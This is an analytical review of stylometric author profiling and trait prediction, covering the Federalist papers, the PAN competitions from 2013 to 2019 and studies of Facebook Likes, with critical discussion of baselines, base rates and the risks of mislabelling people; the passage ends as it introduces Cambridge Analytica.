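# Author profiling and digital-footprint prediction, from stylometry to large language models

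## How writing style came to be used to infer age and gender

Author profiling means predicting characteristics of a text's author, such as age or gender, from the text. It belongs to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, describe it as distinguishing classes of authors by the language their members share, and see uses for it in forensics, security and marketing. An investigator might want to know what sort of person wrote a harassing message, and a company might want to know the age and sex of people who dislike its products.

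Authorship attribution, the older problem in stylometry, means deciding which of several known people wrote a text, and it requires writing samples from each of them. Profiling only requires samples from other people whose age or gender is on record, so anyone with such a collection can profile strangers. Researchers later extended the idea from texts to digital footprints, which are records of people's online behaviour, such as Likes, searches and purchases.

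### From two authors to two groups

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison disagree about who wrote 12 of the papers. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the question in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), a summary of their 1964 book. Hamilton and Madison had very similar writing styles. In their undisputed papers, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's averaged 34.59.

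Mosteller and Wallace therefore counted individual words. They thought that words whose frequency depends on the subject, which they called contextual, were dangerous as evidence. "War", for example, is frequent in an essay on armies and rare in an essay on voting, whoever the author is. Function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold sentences together, occur at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, adds that writers choose function words unconsciously, which makes the habit hard to disguise.

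Mosteller and Wallace chose 30 of 165 candidate words and combined the evidence from all 30. They concluded that Madison very probably wrote all 12 disputed Federalist papers. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where they put the odds for Madison at 80 to 1 after correcting for known exaggerations in the method. To their surprise, the most common words, such as "to", "of" and "by", provided more evidence than rarer words that either Hamilton or Madison favoured.

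Mosteller and Wallace treated authorship as a problem of sorting texts into classes, as Nerbonne (2007) points out in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a reissue of their book. The classes can be anything, including wanted and unwanted email. The arithmetic is the same when "men" and "women" replace "Hamilton" and "Madison", but the problem is harder because one author is more likely to have consistent habits than a large class of authors, as Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni observed in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (2002).

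### Building and scoring a profiling model

Researchers usually use supervised learning, in which they collect texts labeled with the author's age or gender and fit a model to them. They score the model's predictions against such labels, called the ground truth, though the labels can be wrong. Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, in *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (2011), took their labels from user profiles on the Belgian site Netlog, could not check them by hand, and treated any false ones as noise.

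Next, researchers turn each text into features, which are measurable properties such as how often a word occurs. They count function words and parts of speech (noun, preposition and so on), the latter of which capture something of sentence structure. They also count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters, and runs of parts of speech, such as the preposition, article and noun in "above the table". Counting topic words often raises accuracy, but their frequency can depend on what a text is about rather than who wrote it, which is the danger Mosteller and Wallace saw in "war".

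The researchers then fit a classifier, a rule that converts the features into a predicted class. Koppel and colleagues used one that gives each feature a weight. It processes the training documents one at a time, and after each wrong prediction it adjusts the weights, making the largest changes to those of the features most prominent in that document. Over many rounds, the weights of irrelevant features shrink towards zero.

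Finally, they test the classifier on authors whose texts played no part in the fitting. Mosteller and Wallace measured the effect of testing on new texts in a simpler version of their analysis, choosing and weighting words on 48 papers and trying the result on 48 others. The gap between Hamilton's and Madison's average scores fell from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. "Upon" lost none of its power to separate the two, while the words marked in advance as most likely to be contextual lost about three quarters of theirs. In profiling, all of an author's texts must go in the same set, either for fitting or for testing. If one blogger's posts appear in both, the model can score well by attributing posts to that blogger instead of detecting traits shared by people of the same age or gender.

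Accuracy is the share of cases predicted correctly. It means little without a baseline, the score of a trivial method such as random guessing or always choosing the most common class. The baseline depends on the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the population being studied. Random guessing scores 50% on a corpus with equal numbers of men and women, while answering "man" every time scores 90% on a forum where nine users in ten are men.

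To see how word counts become a prediction, suppose a 1,000-word text comes from either group A or group B, and we know the average rates of two words in each group. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of a rare event with a known average. If we expect a word to appear *a* times in a text of this length from group A and *b* times in one from group B, and it appears *x* times, then the likelihood ratio in favour of A is (a/b)^x × e^(b − a).

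| | Expected from A | Expected from B | Found in the text | Likelihood ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word one | 12 | 8 | 12 | about 2.4 |
| Word two | 15 | 20 | 14 | about 2.6 |

The product of the ratios is about 6.3. Starting from even odds, which assume a base rate of one half, the odds that the author belongs to group A become 6.3 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. If only one author in ten belongs to A, the same text gives a probability of about 41%, and B becomes the better guess.

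Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two word counts are independent within each group. But word counts are correlated. A writer who uses many pronouns, for example, needs fewer nouns and so fewer articles. When two counts carry overlapping information, multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence, so the 86% is too high. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that they should cut their log odds by about 9% to account for correlation.

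The Poisson model also assumes that a writer uses a word at the same rate from one text to the next. When Mosteller and Wallace let the rates vary, the odds for one of Hamilton's essays fell by a factor of 22,000. Rates must vary more across a group of thousands of people than within one man's writing. Koppel and colleagues tried inferring gender with naive Bayes, a type of classifier that treats features as independent. It scored 64.4% on fiction and 60.9% on non-fiction, well below the classifier they preferred.

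### The early results for gender and age

In May 2000, Argamon told a linguists' mailing list that he and his colleagues could tell male from female authors about 72% of the time from pronouns, prepositions and similar words (*Refs on Gender variation in written text?*, Argamon 2000). He asked whether anyone knew of other work on written texts, since most research on gender and language concerned speech.

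Koppel and colleagues ran the full experiment on 566 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of modern British English. The documents were books and articles averaging about 34,000 words, with equal numbers by men and women in every genre. No author supplied more than three, but the researchers divided the collection into test sets by document and mention no rule for keeping an author's works together. They measured 1,081 rates in each document, 405 for function words and 676 for single parts of speech and sequences of two or three. The percentages below are accuracies, against a baseline of 50%.

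| Texts used for training and testing | Function words | Parts of speech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 566 documents | 73.7 | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| Fiction only (264) | 78.8 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Non-fiction only (302) | 68.5 | 67.2 | 82.6 |

The large gain from combining features in non-fiction comes from contrasts that neither kind of feature captures alone. For instance, women used "for" and "with" more than men, but most other prepositions equally often. With only eight features indicating each gender, accuracy was still 79.1% on non-fiction and 76.8% on fiction.

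*Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2003) examined how men's and women's writing differed in a larger selection from the same source, 604 documents with just over 25 million words. Men and women referred to things equally often, counting nouns and pronouns together. Women used more pronouns, especially "I", "you" and "she", and men used more determiners and numbers ("the", "that", "two"). The accuracy figure of about 80% in the paper comes from Koppel's work, so the two publications report the same result. *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation* (Gollub, Potthast and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless lists them as separate findings of about 80% and describes Koppel's texts as blog posts.

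*Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006), by Schler, Koppel, Argamon and Pennebaker, extended this research to blogs. The study combined features of style, including function words, non-dictionary words and hyperlinks, with the topic words that best separated the groups. Its accuracy was about 80% for gender and 75% for age, according to Rangel and colleagues, who ran the PAN competitions that later tested such figures on shared data. Peersman and colleagues give the study's size as 71,000 blogs, while Gollub and colleagues give it as 71,000 blog posts. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which Schler's group released, contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, totaling over 140 million words.

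The age figure is lower than the gender figure, but so is its baseline. The released corpus has equal numbers of men and women, while the largest of its three age groups makes up 43% of the bloggers. If the tested blogs had a similar mix, both predictions beat their baselines by about 30 percentage points. The gaps between the age groups (13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47) also made age easier to predict.

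Peersman and colleagues predicted users' age groups more accurately when the groups were further apart in age. The Netlog posts they used averaged 12 tokens (words, emoticons or punctuation marks). They distinguished users under 16 from those 16 and over with 71.3% accuracy, from those 18 and over with 80.8%, and from those 25 and over with 88.2%.

They wanted to catch adults posing as adolescents, a task in which the base rate matters a great deal. They tested on equal numbers from each group. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 posts came from adults over 25 and that the classifier was right 88.2% of the time about either group. It would flag 88 of the adults' posts, along with nearly 1,200 written by adolescents.

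All but one of the earlier studies had used at least 250 words per text. In the exception, Zhang and Zhang (2010) cut blog posts into 10,000 segments of 15 tokens each. Peersman and colleagues report that Zhang and Zhang's best accuracy for gender was 72.1%. That is only about eight points below the results from whole blogs and books. The average blogger in Schler's corpus wrote enough for more than 480 such segments.

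### Style, topic and convention

Much of what these models detect may be subject matter rather than style. In the fiction Koppel studied, women used "she" 139 times per 10,000 words and men 67 times, and the most likely reason is that women wrote more about women. Argamon and colleagues checked men's greater use of "he" by hand and traced it to a greater number of male characters. Mosteller and Wallace had warned in 1963 that pronouns "appear to be dangerously contextual", yet pronouns became the leading evidence for gender. Models that include topic words among their features, as in the blog study, use subject matter deliberately.

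According to Peersman and colleagues, Herring and Paolillo searched weblogs in a 2006 study for words that Argamon's group had found typical of men and of women. The pair found that use of these words varied with the genre of the writing, but found no correlation with the writer's gender.

Social convention may also explain differences between men's and women's writing. Argamon and colleagues allowed that the differences they found might reflect "subtle sociological effects" and declined to base a theory of male and female minds on them. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, similarly observes that women may use more emotional vocabulary, mainly because of socially conditioned habits of communication.

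But prediction needs only correlation. An advertiser who wants to reach women gains as much from a model that relies on subject matter as from one that relies on syntax, provided both are right equally often. The distinction matters even less to the person profiled. Gjurković himself predicted gender from Reddit comments with more than 90% accuracy, although we would need to know the share of men among the users to compare that with 80% on a balanced corpus.

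I think the reply is sound within its limits, but it means that every accuracy figure depends on the kind of text used to measure it.

Koppel and colleagues trained their classifier on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, then did the reverse. Accuracy fell to barely more than 50%, about the same as guessing.

Word counts suggest why a rule for inferring gender from fiction would fail on non-fiction. In fiction, men used "the" 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times, so frequent use of "the" suggests a male author. In non-fiction, both used it more than 610 times. A rule based on fiction would therefore classify nearly every non-fiction author as male, which is about 50% accurate on a corpus with equal numbers of men and women. The genres differ far more than the sexes do, and the same features and method distinguished fiction from non-fiction with 98% accuracy.

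A model built on books needs new testing, on labeled examples from the new genre, before anyone applies it to chat messages or product reviews. It also needs retesting as time passes. Peersman and colleagues expected chat classifiers to need constant retraining because adolescents keep changing the way they write.

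## The PAN competitions on predicting age and gender, 2013 to 2019

Koppel, Schler and Peersman each tested their models on texts they had gathered themselves. When their accuracies differed, nobody could tell whether the models or the texts were responsible. PAN, a series of competitions in digital text forensics, tested all the models in a competition on the same texts. It began in 2009 with plagiarism detection and added author profiling in 2013. In *Overview of PAN 2019*, Daelemans, Kestemont and colleagues (2019) count 21 teams in the first profiling competition and 55 in the seventh.

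PAN's competitions are shared tasks, in which the organisers publish labeled texts for training, each team builds a system, and the organisers score all the systems on test texts the teams have not seen. In most shared tasks, the teams download the test texts and send back their predictions, but since 2013 PAN's organisers have collected the profiling programs instead. Each team installs its program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer at the organisers' site. The organisers disconnect the machine from the network, load the test texts, run the program, copy out the predictions and restore the machine to its earlier state. As Gollub and colleagues explain, this prevents the test data from leaking and allows the organisers to rerun old programs on new data. This approach also took a lot of work. In 2013, the organisers exchanged 1,493 emails with teams about 118 errors.

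### The 2013 results

The organisers took posts from public social media sites that also gave their users' age and gender. The English collection had 236,600 authors for training and 25,440 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women. The age bands came from Schler's blog study: 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. Because there are gaps between these bands, the scores do not measure how well a system would place a 20-year-old or a 30-year-old.

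The table gives the highest accuracies that Gollub and colleagues report, in per cent. The last column is derived from their counts of English test authors.

| | Best English | Best Spanish | Organisers' baseline | Always the most common answer (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59.2 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Age band | 65.7 | 65.6 | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Both | 38.9 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 28.4 |

The organisers' baseline is random guessing, which makes the age scores look better than they are. Most of the English test authors were in the oldest age band, so a program that always answered "33 to 47" would have scored 56.8% on age. Ten of the 21 teams did no better than that, and the best system beat it by only nine points, compared with 32 over random guessing. One team's three scores exactly match those of a program that gives every author the same gender and the oldest age band.

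The gender scores are far below the roughly 80% reported in earlier studies. Text length can explain only part of the gap. Koppel's documents averaged 34,000 words, while PAN's files had at most 1,000 and some contained a single post. But Zhang and Zhang reached 72.1% on segments of only 15 tokens.

False labels are another possible cause, since users can lie about their age and gender. If a classifier is right about 80% of authors and a share *f* of the test labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f. About 35% of the labels would have to be wrong for this to fall to 59.2%. That seems like a lot, but false labels in the training data would also weaken the classifier, so a smaller share could have the same effect.

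The organisers cleaned up part of this collection for the 2014 competition. They kept authors whose posts averaged more than 100 words and removed apparent fakes by hand, such as accounts that kept advertising the same product. They also removed teenagers who mostly posted copied poetry or homework. *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best English gender score on the cleaned data was only 54.2%. A man who registers as a woman and writes his own posts would probably pass such a check, so false labels may still have played a part, but much of the gap remains unexplained.

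### The second-order representation

López-Monroy and colleagues had the best average over both languages in 2013, and their approach also won in 2014 and 2015. Most systems describe a text by how often each word or n-gram occurs in it, which takes thousands of numbers, most of them zero for a short text. López-Monroy's team instead described a text by its relation to each profile group, such as each age band, and called this a second-order representation.

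The method uses the training texts to measure how strongly each word is associated with each group, giving every word one number per group. It then averages these numbers over the words in a text, giving more weight to words that occur more often. A classifier predicts the author's group from these averages.

Suppose that "homework" has the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three age bands, youngest first, and "mortgage" has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If a text contains "homework" three times, "mortgage" once and no other informative words, its averages are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, which point to the youngest band. These three numbers replace thousands, and even a word that occurs once in a short text contributes to them. However, they don't show the classifier which words produced them.

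In 2014 the team added subprofiles, which split each group into smaller ones so that teenagers with different interests didn't have to be represented by the same average. Their system came first again, but its lead over three of the other nine teams was not statistically significant.

### New genres, personality and dialect

The 2014 competition covered social media, blogs, Twitter and hotel reviews, and used five adjoining age bands from 18–24 to 65 and over. The best score for predicting gender in English was 73.4% on Twitter, 19 points higher than on social media. Rangel and colleagues suggest that Twitter was easier because they supplied up to 1,000 tweets per author and because people write more spontaneously there.

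In 2015, the organisers added personality prediction. Twitter users took a short online test of the "Big Five" traits (extroversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness), with results scaled from −0.5 to +0.5. Rangel and colleagues scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. The lowest average error over the five traits in English was 0.144. This is hard to judge without a baseline, because the organisers do not report the standard deviation of the scores, which is the error a system would make by giving everyone the average score. On the 32 Dutch test authors, the winning team's error for agreeableness was exactly zero. Rangel and colleagues attribute the low Dutch errors to the small number of authors, who varied less.

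In 2017, the teams predicted gender and language variety, the national or regional form of a language. Potthast, Rangel and colleagues (2017) report in *Overview of PAN'17* that the best system picked the correct country out of six English-speaking ones for 89.9% of authors, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. They had labeled the authors by the location of their tweets, so a system could have relied on local place names as well as dialect.

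### Training on Twitter and testing elsewhere

Koppel's classifier had failed when he trained it on fiction and tested it on non-fiction. The 2016 competition, with 22 teams, also trained systems on one genre and tested them on another. The organizers supplied tweets by 428 English-language users for training, then tested the systems on 348 social media authors in a preliminary round and 78 bloggers in the final (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016, *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*).

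The labels for the Twitter users and bloggers came from annotators, who started from public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account or a blog. If a profile gave no birth date, as was usually the case, they inferred the person's age from the year he or she started a degree:

| Age band assigned | Year the degree began |
|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 2006 or later |
| 25 to 34 | from 1997 to 2006 |
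| 35 to 49 | from 1982 to 1996 |
| 50 to 64 | from 1967 to 1981 |
| 65 and over | 1966 or earlier |

The annotators judged gender from the person's name and photograph and discarded anyone they were unsure about. Two worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. The age rule works only for people who went to university straight after school. Someone who started a degree at 30 would appear much too young. Even someone who started at 18 in 2006 could be placed in the 18 to 24 band, despite being 26 when the annotators did this work in 2014. A prediction counted as correct therefore matches an annotator's inference, which may be wrong.

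The best gender accuracy was 75.6% on the English blogs but 55.8% on English social media. The system by Modaresi and colleagues, which came first on the blogs, scored 50.3% on social media, about the same as chance.

The blog score is imprecise because it rests on so few people. Its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* authors, is 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 85%. The organisers' random guesses happened to score 56.4% on the same bloggers. Choosing the highest of 21 scores also favours entries that were lucky. Even so, the gap between blogs and social media is too large to be chance alone, and most of the systems that entered both rounds did better on the blogs.

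The change of genre may not explain the weak social media score. The test authors came from the 2014 competition, when teams had both trained and tested on social media, and the best gender score was 54.2%, so these texts were about as hard for systems trained on the right genre. On the English blogs, the best score was higher in 2016, when teams trained on Twitter, than in 2014, when they trained on blogs (75.6% against 67.9%), possibly because the 2014 teams had only 147 blogs to learn from.

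Changing genre seemed to lower accuracy in Spanish, where the best age score on social media fell from 48.9% in 2014 to 35.9% in 2016, though the 2016 test had only 64 authors. In Dutch, the teams trained on tweets and tested on 500 reviews written by students. The best gender score was 61.8%, and 13 of the 18 systems scored below the random baseline. No Dutch test used the same genre for training and testing, so nobody knows how much of the difficulty came from changing genre.

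### N-grams, bots and celebrities

In 2018, the teams predicted gender from 100 tweets and ten images per author. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018*, report that the most accurate English system using text alone reached 82.2%. Its developers, Saman Daneshvar's team at the University of Ottawa, describe it in *Gender Identification in Twitter using N-grams and LSA* (2018). It works in four steps:

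1. It joins an author's 100 tweets into one text, changes capitals to lower case and replaces links and user names with standard markers.
2. It counts runs of one to three words and of three to five characters. Character runs can capture word endings and unusual spellings. It gives more weight to n-grams that few authors use, and drops any that occur in every author's text or in only one.
3. It applies latent semantic analysis, which combines n-grams that tend to occur in the same authors' texts, and so reduces the counts to 300 numbers per author. This added about one percentage point to the accuracy.
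4. A linear support vector machine separates the men from the women. It treats each author as a point in a space of 300 dimensions and looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups.

The team also counted offensive expressions, on the theory that men swear more. Those counts alone gave about 66% accuracy, but adding them to the n-grams did not improve the results, probably because the n-grams already contained the same information.

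A much simpler baseline that used counts of the 5,000 most common words scored 74.1%. The Ottawa system's one-point lead over the next two text systems was not statistically significant. The system's developers warn that a result on one test set "cannot be considered the ultimate judgment" on a model. A neural network that used both the images and the tweets reached 85.8%. Researchers later tested the language model GPT-4 on the 2018 data.

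Systems in the 2019 competition first had to tell bots, or automated accounts, from people, and then predict each person's gender. The best system correctly classified 95.9% of the English accounts as bot or human. However, 49 of 53 systems mistook one man, who had tweeted a link about a smart refrigerator, for a bot. The best English gender score was 84.3% according to the results table in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019), though the paper gives 84.2% elsewhere. The four highest-ranked teams still relied on n-grams, which they combined with support vector machines, and the highest-ranked neural network came eleventh.

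The 2019 gender score appears to include bots as a third class. Random guessing scored 37%, but would have scored close to 50% if the organisers had scored only men and women. Always giving the most common answer scored 50%. Half of the English test accounts were bots, so a system could get half of the "gender" answers right by recognising them.

PAN also introduced celebrity profiling in 2019. Daelemans and colleagues matched verified Twitter accounts to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and identified 48,335 celebrities with an average of 2,181 tweets each. The systems predicted each person's gender (male, female or non-binary), year of birth, occupation and degree of fame, measured by number of followers. A predicted birth year counted as correct if it fell within a set margin of the true one, which ranged from two to nine years and was wider for older people.

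Seven teams submitted systems. On the first of two test sets, the best one had F1 scores of 0.726 for gender, 0.618 for birth year, 0.551 for fame and 0.515 for occupation. F1 combines the share of a system's predictions for a class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds. The scores can't be read as accuracies, because always answering with the most common of the three genders must be right at least a third of the time but scored only 0.278. That 0.278 fits a version of F1 that weights the three genders equally, however many people are in each.

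### Why the scores do not form a trend

| Year | English test authors | Texts | Source of gender labels | Best gender accuracy, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25,440 | Social media | User profiles | 59.2 |
| 2014 | 3,376 | Social media | User profiles, apparent fakes removed | 54.2 |
| 2014 | 154 | Twitter | Annotators | 73.4 |
| 2015 | 142 | Twitter | Users' own reports | 85.9 |
| 2016 | 348 | Social media, after training on Twitter | User profiles, apparent fakes removed | 55.8 |
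| 2016 | 78 | Blogs, after training on Twitter | Annotators | 75.6 |
| 2017 | 2,400 | Twitter | Dictionaries of names | 82.3 |
| 2018 | Drawn from the 2017 authors | Twitter | As in 2017 | 82.2 |
| 2019 | 2,640, half of them bots | Twitter | Earlier PAN labels, rechecked | 84.3, apparently counting bots |

The gender prediction score is 25 points higher in the last row than in the first, but the texts, labels and classes changed over those six years, so the difference doesn't show that prediction improved by that much. Where the data stayed much the same, the scores barely changed. The best result on English social media was 54.2% in 2014 and 55.8% in 2016, and the best result on the overlapping Twitter data was 82.3% in 2017 and 82.2% in 2018.

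The organisers had kept the teams' programs, so in 2014 they ran the 2013 programs on the new social media texts to compare the two years directly. Most crashed, but López-Monroy's 2013 program scored 54.4% for gender in English, slightly better than every 2014 entry, including his own team's newer system, which scored 52.4%.

Age scores are even less comparable across years. Teams chose among three age bands with gaps between them in 2013, five adjoining bands in 2014 and 2016, and four in 2015. From 2017, the main profiling task no longer included age.

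## Predicting private traits from Facebook Likes, 2013 to 2018

The PAN systems worked mainly from people's writing. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) instead predicted traits such as ethnicity, politics, sexual orientation and personality from Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, photo, product or musician. Likes were public by default at the time. The researchers expected similar results from search histories, browsing logs and card purchases.

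Their 58,466 volunteers, all from the United States, had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell owned. Its users took personality tests and other questionnaires and could agree to share their Facebook data for research.

### From Likes to predictions

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell contained 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. Users had 170 Likes on average, so about 0.3% of the 3.3 billion cells contained a 1.

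Kosinski and colleagues then shrank the table by singular-value decomposition, which approximates a table *M* as the product UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a component, a weighted combination of Likes. U holds the users' scores on the components, and Σ holds the components' sizes. If people who like one hip-hop act tend to like others, those acts get large weights in the same component, and a user who has liked only one of them still scores as a hip-hop fan. They kept the 100 largest components, which replaced the 55,814 entries in each user's row with 100 scores. At PAN in 2018, Daneshvar's team applied the same method to n-gram counts under the name latent semantic analysis.

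The last step was a regression on those 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. For age, the formula is

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where fitting the model means choosing α and the β weights that best match the known ages. For traits with two classes, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). They used only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, because fewer users had labels for these. Only 766 had said whether their parents stayed together, and a model with 100 weights can easily fit the accidents of so small a sample.

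They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the users into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, and used it to predict the traits of the users in the tenth. They repeated this until they had made predictions for all ten parts.

| Trait | Source of the labels | AUC | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | Inspection of profile pictures | 0.95 | 84 |
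| Gender | Facebook profile | 0.93 | 62 |
| Sexual orientation, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 | 96 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 | 65 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 | 90 |
| Sexual orientation, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 | 98 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Online survey | 0.60 | 56 |

The last column is calculated from the class sizes in the paper. In one place, the paper describes the political labels as liberal and conservative. Predictions of relationship status and of alcohol, drug and cigarette use had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73.

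### What "88% of cases" means

According to the paper's abstract, the model "correctly discriminates" between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases. This figure is an AUC, the chance that the model gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other, not the share of men it classifies correctly. For religion, for example, a program that always answered "Christian" would be right for about 90% of these users, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

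For sexual orientation, a "case" is a pair of men, one from each group, and the model ranks them correctly in 88% of pairs. Anyone who wants to label individual men has to choose a cut-off score instead. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal curve of the same width. An AUC of 0.88 then puts the centres of the two curves 1.66 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them is right about 80% of each group. In the study, 4.3% of the men had labels as homosexual. For 1,000 such men, the result is:

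| | Flagged as homosexual | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled homosexual | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| Labeled heterosexual | 191 | 766 | 957 |

The label is correct for only about 15% of the flagged men, because few men have the trait. Peersman's classifier would likewise flag mostly adolescents if adults were rare.

A stricter cut-off for predicting that a man is gay flags fewer men, but a larger share of the flags are correct. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) repeated the modeling on a larger set of myPersonality users and flagged the top-scoring 10% for each trait. They then calculated how many Likes a flagged user would have to hide to drop out of that group. Men flagged as gay would have to hide 5.7 Likes on average, with an average of 10.9 for those flagged correctly and 3.2 for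 the rest. These averages imply that only about 32% of the flags were correct, though that is about seven times the base rate of 4.6%.

How much these errors matter depends on how the predictions are used. An advertiser loses little by showing an ad to the wrong man, but for the man, a wrong label can be as dangerous as a right one. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions "could pose a threat to an individual's well-being, freedom, or even life". They mention a US retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them offers. Such offers could expose an unmarried woman to danger from her family, whether or not she was pregnant. In a country that punishes homosexuality, using the cut-off in the table would put the 191 wrongly labelled men at risk along with the 34 labelled correctly.

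The labels also miss the people with the most to lose from being identified. A man who conceals his orientation would probably leave the "Interested in" field blank, which excludes him from the test, or say he is interested in women, which makes him count as heterosexual. The study therefore can't measure how well the model detects such men.

### Indirect cues

Some Likes had an obvious connection to the trait they predicted, such as "No H8 Campaign" for homosexuality, but fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had Likes for explicitly gay groups. The model relied more on popular pages that were each slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Other Likes were predictive for no evident reason, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

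People cannot protect themselves just by avoiding revealing pages. They could in principle hide the right Likes, and Chen and colleagues found that flagged users needed to hide only about 7.5 on average over 23 traits, or 2 to 3% of their Likes. But users would need to know which ones to hide, and the company making the predictions could make hiding harder by choosing a different model. With naive Bayes, the average rose to about 51, because someone who hides one hip-hop page still has the others, and naive Bayes counts each of them in full. Chen and colleagues found this model slightly less accurate, so a company that used it might have to give up some accuracy.

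### Personality, intelligence and age

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation, *r*, between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Age came from Facebook profiles, personality from a 20-item questionnaire, intelligence from the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices test, and life satisfaction from a standard survey scale.

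A correlation, r, can be converted into a root mean square error, the measure PAN used for personality. The best straight-line prediction has an error √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone.

| Trait | Correlation | Error, as a share of the error from always giving the average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 | 66 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 90 |
| Intelligence | 0.39 | 92 |
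| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 99 |

Predictions of age from Likes had a typical error of about 6.6 years, compared with a standard deviation of 10 years in users' ages. For Openness, the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average score for every user.

Kosinski and colleagues judged a user's Likes to be roughly as informative about Openness as the user's test score, because the scores of people who took the questionnaire twice correlated at only 0.50. The comparison is fair, but it depends on a short and noisy test. Under the usual model of measurement error, a perfect measure of Openness would correlate with that test at √0.50, or about 0.71, well above the 0.43 achieved with Likes. For the other personality traits, the correlations between Likes-based predictions and test scores were about half the test's own reliability.

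*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used a longer test than the previous study, with 86,220 volunteers answering 100 personality questions about themselves. Predictions from Likes correlated with these self-ratings at 0.56, while questionnaire ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. By the formula above, the computer's error was 83% of that from always giving the average, and the friends' was 87%, so the computer was only slightly more accurate. The comparison also favoured the computer, because its model was fitted to match self-ratings, while the friends simply gave their opinions. However, the computer's judgments were also better than the friends' at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health, and for some outcomes they were more accurate than the self-ratings.

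### Predicting the same traits from words

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) returned to text, using 15.4 million Facebook posts by about 75,000 myPersonality users who had each written at least 1,000 words. Their features were words, phrases of up to three words, and 2,000 topics (groups of words that a program had found to occur together). They fitted their models on three quarters of the users and tested them on the rest.

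The models predicted gender with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing "female". The correlation was 0.84 for age and ranged from 0.31 to 0.42 for the five personality traits. Openness was again the easiest trait to predict, with a correlation close to the 0.43 from Likes.

The gender score is far above the 59.2% of PAN's best English system that year. The Facebook users had written much more, 4,129 words on average, and people may be less likely to give a false gender on a profile their friends can see. Short texts and false labels may therefore have lowered the PAN scores, though neither study tested this.

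Much of the predictive signal came from what people wrote about. Teenagers wrote about homework, for example, and extraverts used the word "party". The topics alone predicted gender with 87.5% accuracy. A standard set of 64 word categories chosen by psychologists did worse, with 78.4% accuracy for gender and correlations of at most 0.29 for personality.

Schwartz and colleagues also explain why some earlier personality results looked better than theirs. Those studies had left out people with middling scores. Schwartz's team got similar figures when they did the same, but such a model is no use on strangers, because nobody knows in advance which of them have middling scores.

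All of these studies used volunteers from a single app, so they provide little evidence of how well the models would work on people who never signed up for it.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British SCL group, wanted to apply this kind of prediction to American voters. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the firm learned of the University of Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014 and approached academics there.

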